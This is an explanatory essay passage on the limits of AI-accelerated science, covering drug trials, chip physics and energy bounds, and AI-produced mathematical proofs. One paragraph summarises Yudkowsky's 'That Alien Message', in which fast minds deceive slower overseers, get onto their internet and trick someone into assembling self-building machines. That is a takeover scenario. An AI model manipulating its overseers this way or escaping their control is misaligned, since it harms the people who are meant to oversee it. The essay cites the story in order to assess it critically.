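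The hint of a benefit came from forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest single daily dose and fell by 20.3 in the 17 on placebo. With so few patients, these averages are imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, is 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for placebo. Treating the groups as independent gives a difference of about 119 millilitres, with an interval from just below zero to roughly 245, so the drug may work well or not at all. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the quality-of-life data as largely inconclusive.

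### Waiting for biology and waiting for people

Phase III should settle much of this. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that 47 centres in China will measure how much lung capacity patients lose over a year. Insilico Medicine quoted the lead investigator in September 2026 as expecting approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well. Rentosertib would then reach patients in 2029 or 2030, ten years or more after the project began. Even if a machine had chosen the target and designed the drug instantly, it would have saved only 18 months.

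Much of the wait has little to do with biology. If all 320 patients started on the same day and the regulator decided a month after they finished, Phase III would take about 13 months. The rest of the three to four years is spent finding patients, analysing results and reviewing them. Phase IIa took only 12 weeks per patient, but about 17 months passed between the first dose and the first results, and another 22 months before anyone took the drug in Phase III. Some of that time was needed for checks, but companies can choose to shorten such gaps. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico Medicine skipped a further Phase II trial in China.

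The 52 weeks themselves are harder to remove, because the question is what happens to the lungs over a year. A trial that measures how many cancer patients survive for five years must also wait five years after the last patient joins. Developers can sometimes use an early sign instead, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but this can mislead them. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with more of these heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later ran a large trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on placebo.

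The size of a drug's effect also determines how many patients a trial needs. If patients' results have a standard deviation of σ, and the drug improves the average by δ, each group needs about 16σ²/δ² people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. In the rentosertib trial, σ was roughly 190 millilitres.

| Improvement over placebo | Patients per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 120 ml | 40 | 80 |
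| 60 ml | 160 | 320 |
| 30 ml | 642 | 1,284 |

Halving a drug's effect quadruples the number of patients a trial needs. The middle row matches the planned Phase III trial only by coincidence, because that trial uses a different measure. A better designer could therefore shorten trials by finding drugs that work much better, without changing biology or the rules.

### Who found the enzyme system?

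On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, announced a find from its new biology laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says Claude needed "only high-level direction" from Anthropic's scientists. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, was also first noticed as a strange repeating pattern in DNA.

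Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that scientists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 copies of the model picked out 3,500 candidates, which Claude narrowed to 20. One copy found a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic said the analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no journal has reviewed the work. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called it "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota said the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing.

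Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) carried the New York Times report of his account. According to a Russian summary, The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and his group identified the associated RNA more than a year ago, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and papers to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them for training.

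Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. Mestre's work was unpublished, so the lack of an earlier publication does not resolve his complaint. The other two claims would resolve it if true, but nobody outside the company has reported checking them. In early October Mestre told CNN that the two groups had made "essentially the same finding", and the dispute remained open.

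If Claude found the pattern independently, it quickly spotted something that very few specialists had noticed. Its 21 hours can't fairly be compared with Mestre's four years, though, because his group did much more than search a database. If his drafts influenced the result, Claude passed on knowledge it had received from people, as Tasmanian learners did, and found less itself. Either way, the search relied on DNA that other laboratories had sequenced and shared, and only experiments can establish what the enzymes do.

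### Amodei's five factors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, trained as a biologist, and in 2024 he published a long essay on how far AI could speed up science. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and lists five factors that could hold it back:

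- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments must follow one another.
- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic or too tangled to predict.
- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
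- **Physical laws.** For example, nothing travels faster than light.

Amodei thinks intelligence would gradually find ways around most of these, such as laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. He guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He argues that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as CRISPR, and that smarter researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. A few people make many of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier, and most do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

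He doubts that a century's progress could fit into one year, because some experiments must still follow others. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes a footnote adding that even much smarter AI would have less effect than people imagine, for the same reason. A commenter there replied that nobody can be confident these bottlenecks would remain unavoidable if they received more thought than civilisation has ever devoted to any subject.

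The history of medicines supports much of Amodei's list of factors that limit intelligence. Rentosertib illustrates two of them, the slow speed of the outside world and constraints from humans. AlphaFold illustrates the need for data, since it succeeded in one of the few parts of biology with a large, clean, shared archive. The heart drugs illustrate intrinsic complexity. Physical laws have hardly mattered so far, and no known law prevents a drug from curing lung fibrosis.

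His evidence that discoveries come late for lack of ingenuity is weaker than it looks. He notes that biologists knew of CRISPR for about 25 years before they used it to edit genes. But they did not work out that it was a defence against viruses until 2005, when they matched the DNA between CRISPR's repeats to known viruses. They could not have done that in 1987, when databases held far less viral DNA. A cleverer biologist would have shortened the delay but would still have had to wait for the sequencing.

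The forecast of cures depends even more on how fast trials can go. Amodei expects a drug to take about a year from start to finish, with a few attempts at each problem. On rentosertib's timetable, a drug that a superhuman mind designed on its first day would reach patients only at the end of the ten years, leaving no time for a second attempt. He answers that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and the formula for the size of a trial supports this. His best example is the covid vaccines. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised it 11 months later. The trials produced clear results quickly because the vaccines worked very well and many people were catching the disease. Governments also paid for manufacturing in advance.

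Trials that fast are rarer for slow diseases. A drug against ageing could have a large effect that takes decades to appear, and Amodei accepts that researchers would need reliable early signs of ageing to test one. Finding major tools ten times as often seems plausible to me, but only as a conjecture about laboratories. It would not by itself deliver the cures he lists within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar point about the gap between inventing something and putting it to use.

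### Getting more from each experiment

A better mind might not need as many experiments. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where the average person has an IQ of 140 and Einsteins are common. Stars start to flicker, sending one bit (a single yes or no) each second. They stop after almost seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, and people spend ten years analysing what turns out to be one frame of a picture from another universe. After a few more frames, they have worked out most of that universe's physics. The aliens who sent the message are slow and rather stupid. The humans learn the aliens' psychology, talk their way on to the aliens' internet, solve the alien version of protein folding by thought, and trick somebody into mixing vials whose contents build tiny machines.

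Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his data. He agrees that there is a hard limit on how much can be learned from data, because one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But people tend to assume that a limit is close to what they are used to. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

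Under Yudkowsky's limit, fifteen perfect yes-or-no answers would be enough to pick out one of the roughly 20,000 human genes that carry instructions for proteins, because they can separate 32,768 possibilities, though biologists may run thousands of experiments to find the gene behind a disease. Choosing experiments well also reduces the number needed. Testing 1,000 candidates one at a time takes about 500 tests on average, while halving the list each time takes ten. Insilico Medicine says its programmes make and test only 60 to 200 molecules before choosing a drug. AlphaFold is the best support for Yudkowsky so far, because it produced answers from existing sequences that biologists had failed to get from them. If better judgement raised the success rate of drugs in trials from one in ten to one in two, each new medicine would take two attempts on average instead of ten.

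His webcam example also shows where the argument fails. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by about one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, the difference is about a nanometre, perhaps a million times too small for a webcam to detect. The superintelligence could think of general relativity, but it could not determine from the frames which theory was right. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says relativity might not be the leading hypothesis. His list of limits includes the rule that a bit provides no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

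The humans in the story also think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, since half a billion years pass on Earth during three of the aliens' days. The factor in Amodei's essay is 10 to 100. Even so, the humans have to wait ten years for each new frame, and they need the aliens' laboratories to make anything. Their vials then work as planned, which drug developers have little reason to expect.

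In medicine the argument is therefore strongest before trials begin, when researchers choose a target, design a molecule and decide which experiment to run next. It weakens when existing data fit several answers equally well. The case for the heart drugs rested on reasonable inferences, and doctors had to count deaths to discover the mistake. A mind that knew far more biology might have predicted it, but might also have found good reasons both for and against the drugs. The Phase IIa data on rentosertib are likewise consistent with the drug being either valuable or useless, and nobody in that trial took it for longer than 12 weeks.

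## Computer chips: the physical limits on thinking machines

A computer chip is a piece of silicon, often smaller than a postage stamp, that holds billions of electrical switches called transistors. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. He later changed the figure to two years, and the industry roughly kept to this trend, known as Moore's law, for decades. Chipmakers, like drug developers, spend years waiting for results, in their case from machines and factories. Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing needs, while nobody can calculate how good a medicine could be. An artificial mind would have to run on chips or something like them, so their limits would apply to it too.

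### Light from exploding tin

Manufacturers print transistors with light. They project a pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating, and etch away the parts they don't want. Light spreads at edges, which blurs the pattern. In a single exposure, the narrowest line that can be printed next to a gap of the same width is

line width = 0.25 × λ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The table compares this minimum with the line widths ASML gives for its products. ASML is the Dutch company that builds the most advanced printing machines.

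| Light | λ (nm) | NA | Minimum line (nm) | ASML's figure (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet | 193 | 1.35 | 36 | 38 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 | 13 |
| EUV with newer optics | 13.5 | 0.55 | 6 | 8 |

This is a conditional limit, because it applies to one exposure. Chipmakers got below 36 nanometres with deep ultraviolet by printing every second line and then filling in the others, which took more steps and cost more. EUV light made many of those extra steps unnecessary, but no lamp or laser could produce enough of it. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes the solution:

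1. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide, through a vacuum at 70 metres per second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake.
3. A stronger pulse turns the pancake into plasma, a gas of charged particles, which gives off EUV light.

The newest commercial machines do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*, and the plasma is 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machines use mirrors with more than 100 layers instead of lenses. Each mirror still absorbs about 30 per cent of the light that hits it, so the source has to be very powerful because less than 3 per cent of its light is left after ten reflections.

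Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than 30 years to go from the first images to a product on sale. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a company history, begins with the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita, who projected those images in the mid-1980s using mirrors that built on Russian research. His audience was highly sceptical when he presented the results in 1986. American national laboratories took up the idea with government money and later with support from Intel and other chipmakers. ASML started its own programme in 1997 and shipped prototypes in 2006, the year the programme's leader, Jos Benschop, had expected EUV to be in volume production. The first product containing EUV-made chips, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019.

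The light source caused much of the delay. In 2010 it produced one watt, but customers needed about 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. ASML reached that target in 2018. Engineers found some improvements, such as flattening the droplet first, by studying the plasma. A better mind might have predicted these sooner, but it would still have had to build each source and run it to find out what failed. Chipmakers also needed years to adapt their masks, chemicals and design software to the new light.

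No company or country could easily have done this alone. The German firms ZEISS and TRUMPF supply the mirrors and lasers, and an American company that ASML bought in 2013 developed the light source. ASML buys about 80 per cent of its materials from other firms. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, it had 5,100 suppliers and spent €4.7 billion on research and development that year. Its customers, in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and elsewhere, then need hundreds of other processing steps to turn a wafer into chips.

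### Eighteen times the researchers

Keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. It calculates the number of researchers that the industry's research spending could have hired at the wages of skilled workers. Density grew at a steady rate over this period. At one doubling every two years, each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before.

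Critics mostly accept these figures but dispute what they mean. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to expect a fixed number of researchers to keep doubling anything. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the next must add about 32 million times as many transistors to a given area as the first did. If that takes 25 times as many researchers, each adds over a million times as many transistors as a researcher did in the 1970s. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, explains that Bloom and colleagues measured proportional growth because economists' models of long-run growth do. The absolute and proportional measures are both correct, and which matters more depends on whether a chip's value rises with its transistor count or with the number of times that count has doubled.

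Others object that density is only one way to improve a computer. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, agrees that transistors can't shrink much further but calls fears of stagnation in computing premature, since engineers are also improving energy efficiency, among other things. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that progress comes largely from new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses. Clancy replies that Bloom and colleagues also found rising research costs in measures that should capture such switches, including years of life saved and the growth of whole firms.

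Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* presents a newer challenge by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents. They estimate that the average American firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50 per cent since 1977, though the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have risen at all. They think good ideas are as common as before but markets have become worse at rewarding the firms that have them. That may explain slow growth in the wider economy, but it does little to explain the chip figures, because density is measured on the chips themselves and the industry sold every new generation in huge numbers.

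The 18-fold increase shows that progress got harder, but not how close chips are to any limit. It is also a poor guide to what a huge number of artificial researchers could do. If progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many would double chip density every ten weeks. But a wafer with the most advanced chips spends about three months in the factory, so the researchers would have to design each generation before seeing the previous one work.

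### Heat, leakage and wires

For about 30 years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained why in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If designers shrink every length to 0.7 times its original size, each transistor takes up half the area. The table shows how the heat changes when they can also cut the voltage by the same factor and when they can't.

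| After one shrink | Voltage falls | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Switching speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2 | × 2 |
| Heat per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2 |

As long as the voltage kept falling, designers could double the number of transistors and speed them up without making the chip hotter. At a fixed voltage, five shrinks would make each square millimetre give off 32 times as much heat. The encyclopaedia article *Moore's law* dates the end of Dennard's rule to the 2000s, when designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage.

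It stopped because of leakage. A transistor turns off by raising an energy barrier that electrons must cross, but heat gives a few of them enough energy to get over it. At room temperature, cutting this leakage current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts, however well the transistor is made. If a designer lowers the barrier by 120 millivolts to save power, leakage rises a hundredfold in each of the chip's billions of transistors. This limit is conditional too. In some experimental transistors, electrons tunnel through the barrier, which can let the transistors switch off more sharply, but so far they carry too little current to replace ordinary ones.

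Intel's fastest desktop processors went from 25 million cycles a second in 1989 to 3.8 billion in 2004, a 150-fold increase. By 2024 they had reached only about 6 billion. *Measuring Moore's Law*, by the economist Kenneth Flamm, also found that improvements in processor performance slowed dramatically after the late 1990s. Designers began putting many processors on one chip. This speeds up work that can be split into parts and run at the same time, including most of the arithmetic in neural networks, but it does little for work whose steps must run in order.

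Wires also became a problem. The delay along a wire is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance, and both grow with its length, so doubling the length quadruples the delay. Halving a wire's width and thickness quadruples its resistance but hardly changes its capacitance, so a signal takes about four times as long to cross the chip. Engineers split long wires with amplifiers, because ten short stretches together have a tenth of the delay of one long wire, but each amplifier uses power. Even at the speed of light, a signal travels just five centimetres in one cycle of a clock running at 6 billion cycles per second. Moving data now often takes more energy than calculating with it. The Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip took more than 100 times as much energy as multiplying it.

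Engineers have got past some of these obstacles by changing the design. An article in Scientific American, written when the newest transistors were 22 nanometres, warned that at about 10 nanometres a single stray boron atom would make them unpredictable. Manufacturers have since reduced this problem by keeping the current-carrying part of the transistor almost free of such atoms and surrounding that part with the electrode that controls it. TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of what it calls 2-nanometre chips in late 2025. The name is a label rather than a measurement, and the closest wires are still roughly 20 nanometres apart. TSMC says these chips use 25 to 30 per cent less power than its previous generation at the same speed and fit at least 15 per cent more transistors into the same area, which is well short of a doubling.

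The printing machines are still improving. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports about ten deliveries of EUV machines with the newer optics, which Intel plans to use for its next generation of chips. ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source in April 2025. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that it should be ready for mass production by 2030 and let a machine print 330 wafers an hour, about 50% more than now. This will make chips cheaper without making their transistors smaller.

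### The least energy that erasing a bit can take

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information must produce heat. Imagine a one-bit memory as a box containing a single gas particle, which is in the left half for 0 and the right half for 1. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the particle on the left wherever it started. It can do this in two steps:

1. Remove the partition between the halves, so that the particle can be anywhere in the box.
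2. Push a piston in slowly from the right until the particle has only the left half. At volume V, a single particle presses back with a pressure of kT/V, where T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume halves gives kT ln 2.

The particle has no more energy at the end than at the beginning, so all of this work leaves as heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is

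1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

One joule is therefore enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The minimum applies to any kind of memory, and in 2012 physicists came close to it with a tiny glass bead held by a laser. Cooling the computer does not lower the total energy needed. At 3 kelvin each erasure takes a hundredth of the energy, but even a perfect refrigerator would use the other 99 hundredths to move the heat into a room at 300 kelvin.

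Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note, uses this minimum to estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could become. Adding or multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 16 bits as input and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8 bits, which the note rounds up to 10. At that rate, one joule could power about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ per joule, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

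That figure holds only if the chip erases nothing while it works out the answer. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, and most of them discard information. Real switches also need far more than the minimum energy to be reliable. For heat to flip a switch by accident only once in 10¹⁵ chances, the switch's energy barrier must be about 50 times kT ln 2, and today's circuits dissipate that energy every time they switch. If a multiplication involves 500 such switchings, a joule is enough for about 10¹⁶ operations, and the room for improvement shrinks to about three orders of magnitude. Forethought cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that present technology could improve about 200-fold, or a little over two orders of magnitude. Improving by all six orders of magnitude would require a different kind of circuit.

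Such circuits could also go beyond six. Landauer's limit is a hard limit on erasing a bit, but it limits computing only when the computer erases bits, which it does not have to do. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate passes both inputs through and puts the answer on a third wire, so the inputs can always be recovered. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that any computation can work this way. The machine calculates the answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its working memory to its original state without erasing anything.

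Reversible computers need more memory and more steps, and their circuits save energy only if they switch slowly. Stray heat also causes errors, and correcting them does erase bits. Nobody has built a reversible computer that beats ordinary chips at useful work. No known law rules one out, though, so 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule is not a firm limit.

### Brains and chips

A resting person uses about 60 to 80 watts, according to *But won't we run out of data* (If Anyone Builds It). The brain uses about 20 per cent of that, according to *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American), which comes to 12 to 16 watts. Forethought assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or about 10¹⁵ a second over 30 years. At that rate, the brain would perform roughly 7 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about seven times as many as a current chip. But nobody knows how to convert the activity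 of neurons into computer operations, and published estimates differ by a factor of 100 in either direction, so current chips may already be more efficient than the brain.

Chips are faster than brains at each step. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor goes through billions of cycles. Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 metres per second, and signals between chips travel more than a million times faster.

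Some of the brain's limits come from its materials. Neurons send signals through tiny protein valves, which heat can open by accident. According to Scientific American, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons, the fibres that carry the signals, become hopelessly noisy below about 150 to 200 nanometres across. The brain's thinnest axons are already close to that width. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling the width doubles the energy used and adds only about 40 per cent to the speed. Larger brains also devote a larger share of their volume to wiring, so adding neurons brings diminishing returns. Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit like the one the speed of light sets on travel. A machine does not use these protein valves, so their limits show little about how well a mind made of other materials could think.

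### Thirty-two orders of magnitude

Forethought's note considers two sources of growth besides better chips. Programs could do more with each operation, and industry could build and power many more chips. These gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. The note covers only the limits set by physics, leaving out laws, costs and other human constraints. Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident in the methods and conclusions.

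| Source | Orders of magnitude | Running total | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 | A future model needs 100,000 times as much computing to learn as a person, and learning could become far more efficient than a person's |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 | Ten erasures per operation, each at Landauer's limit |
| Production on Earth | 5 | 23 | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold, and solar power raises the energy supply 3,000-fold |
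| Production in space | 9 | 32 | Collectors capture all of the sun's output |

The software figure is the least certain. Forethought compared a person's 10²⁴ operations with the 10²⁹ it expected would be needed to train GPT-6, then a hypothetical model. If an operation is equally useful in both, a program that learned as efficiently as a person would need five orders of magnitude fewer. Forethought added another four to ten orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution was a blind search that had to work with living cells. The total is nine to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

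The estimate of four to ten comes from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. In a discussion of their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them said he had interviewed people and asked them to guess the size of possible improvements. He called the estimates "especially speculative". The human brain runs on about 15 watts, so it is physically possible to learn as a person does with that much power. This supports the first five, if the count of the brain's operations is roughly right, but there is no comparable evidence for the rest.

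The production figures are much easier to check. AI chips now use perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, so a 100-fold increase would bring them to between 10 and 30 per cent. A further 3,000-fold increase would make the total increase 300,000-fold, or a little over five orders of magnitude. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. Even if the 3,000-fold increase applied only to electricity, solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight would have to cover more than half of the planet, including the oceans. Capturing the sun's whole output would take collectors all around it. No known law forbids either project, but more intelligence would not remove the need to mine, launch and assemble the parts.

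More computing does not bring proportionally more ability. Davidson and Houlden treat 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains as roughly equal to 30 years of AI progress at the recent pace. At that rate, the 23 orders of magnitude available on Earth would bring about 23 years of progress, and this estimate doesn't consider how much of that progress would turn into achievements in the world. Progress since 2023 has been remarkably fast, so 23 more years of it would be a great deal, but it would not produce a mind anywhere near 10²³ times as capable as today's AI.

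A language model's loss measures how far its predictions are from the real text. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that loss falls predictably as developers add data, model size and computing. A 2022 analysis by DeepMind implies that each tenfold increase in training computation removes only about 30 per cent of the error that training can still remove, so six tenfold increases would leave about 12 per cent of that error. Loss is an imperfect measure of ability, because a small fall in loss can still bring a useful new skill. Some tasks also limit how much more computing can help. A perfect chess player could not beat another perfect player, and more computing can't make up for measurements a weather model lacks.

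### What machines have added

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve computer programs. People supply a starting program and an automatic test. The language models suggest changes, the test scores each new version, and the system makes further changes to the best ones. Like Urania, the program that designed gravitational-wave detectors, AlphaEvolve can work only where a computer can score the result.

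Google DeepMind reported several gains in its own computing:

- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle.
- A faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications sped up one part of the training of its Gemini models by 23 per cent and cut their total training time by 1 per cent.
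- Changes to low-level code for another common step in AI models made it up to 32.5 per cent faster.
- A small change to an arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits, and engineers included it in a coming Google chip after checking it.

AlphaEvolve also found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers), using 48 multiplications. The obvious method takes 64. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, but a month later other researchers published a version that does not need them. Many people had worked on fast matrix multiplication for 56 years, so this is another case where a machine found something they had missed, though it saved only one multiplication in 49.

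Machines also help design chips and the equipment that makes them. Google uses a program called AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on its AI chips, and said in 2024 that across three generations of chips, the program had made the wires about 3 to 6 per cent shorter than in human designs. Outside researchers have disputed how well Google's method compares with ordinary design software. ASML says that neural networks could cut one simulation of its light source from 24 hours to a few seconds, which would let engineers simulate thousands of designs in the time that one takes now. They would still have to build the best designs and test them by firing lasers at real tin.

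These figures all come from the companies themselves, and most of the gains are small compared with the room left for improvement. A tenfold gain would take 230 successive 1 per cent cuts in training time, but only 11 successive improvements of 23 per cent.

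## Mathematics: a field with no experiments to wait for

A mathematical proof is a chain of reasoning from agreed assumptions to a conclusion. Finding one takes thought, and checking one takes more thought or a computer, but neither requires making a chip or following patients for a year. If a shortage of good thinking slows research anywhere, it should slow mathematics, and a more capable mind should speed up mathematics more than medicine. Before 2026, nearly all the evidence on this came from people, working alone or in groups. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs for some of the most famous open problems in the field, including the Riemann hypothesis.

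### A proof of more than 10,000 pages

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as all the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Many groups break down into smaller ones, much as 15 breaks down into 3 and 5. Those that don't are called simple, and they are like prime numbers. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, form a simple group. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The largest exception has about 8 × 10⁵³ symmetries.

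About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, mostly between 1955 and 2004, in several hundred articles that run to more than 10,000 pages. In 1972 the American mathematician Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan that let people work on separate cases. A finished theorem works like one of Apollo's interface documents, because later authors can rely on it without reading its proof.

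This convenience also let a gap go unrepaired for about 20 years. Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete because he believed Geoffrey Mason had dealt with a difficult case, the quasithin groups. Mason had written about 800 pages but had neither finished nor published them. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new argument of about 1,200 pages. Four years later two other mathematicians supplied a small case that everyone had overlooked because of a calculation error, and neither repair changed the list.

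Few people have ever understood the whole proof, and many of those who did have retired or died. Gorenstein and two colleagues began a simpler version, which they expected to fill about 5,000 pages. The first volume came out in 1994, and the tenth, in 2023, still did not finish the work. If nobody learns the subject from the remaining experts, the proof will still be in libraries, but the next person to find a gap may have to rebuild the skill needed to repair it, as the Tongan weavers did.

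### From 70 million to 246

Some primes come in pairs that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians have long believed there are infinitely many such pairs. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, then a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. He had not tried to find the smallest number his method could give.

Terence Tao and others took this up as a Polymath project, in which anyone may contribute to a proof on public blogs and a wiki. Zhang's argument has three stages:

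1. Estimates of how evenly the primes are spread determine how small a certain number, k, can be.
2. Take a pattern of k whole numbers that misses at least one remainder for every prime. The pattern (0, 2, 6) qualifies. (0, 2, 4) does not, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. If k is large enough, infinitely many shifted copies of the pattern contain at least two primes.
3. Two primes in the same copy can't be further apart than the pattern is wide, so the narrowest pattern gives the best result.

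Each stage passes a single number to the next, so specialists could improve the estimates while others reduced k or searched by computer for narrower patterns. Few of them had to master the whole argument. In about two months they cut k from 3.5 million to 632 and the gap from 70 million to 4,680.

That November James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate and had not taken part in the project, announced a gap of 600. His better method for the second stage did not need Zhang's hardest estimates. Tao had independently found much the same idea. Maynard then joined the project, which reduced the gap to 246 by April 2014. The crowd was very good at getting better results from an existing method, but Maynard and Tao had found the better method separately.

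Even assuming a strong unproved conjecture, the method reaches only 6, and an obstacle called the parity problem stops this kind of argument from reaching 2. This limit is conditional because it applies only to the technique, and someone might still prove the result another way.

### Ten thousand agents and one mathematician

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that it can. The proof describes a swirl of fluid that spirals inwards and stretches long and thin, speeding up as it shrinks.

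About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model produced it in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is a century of work for one copy. OpenAI told some groups of copies to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Copies could talk only within their own group. Later, another program collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. Occasional contact between subgroups also worked best in Derex and Boyd's experiment, which had a similar arrangement. By Brooks's formula, 10,000 copies have about 50 million possible links, but these copies sent only 2.7 million messages.

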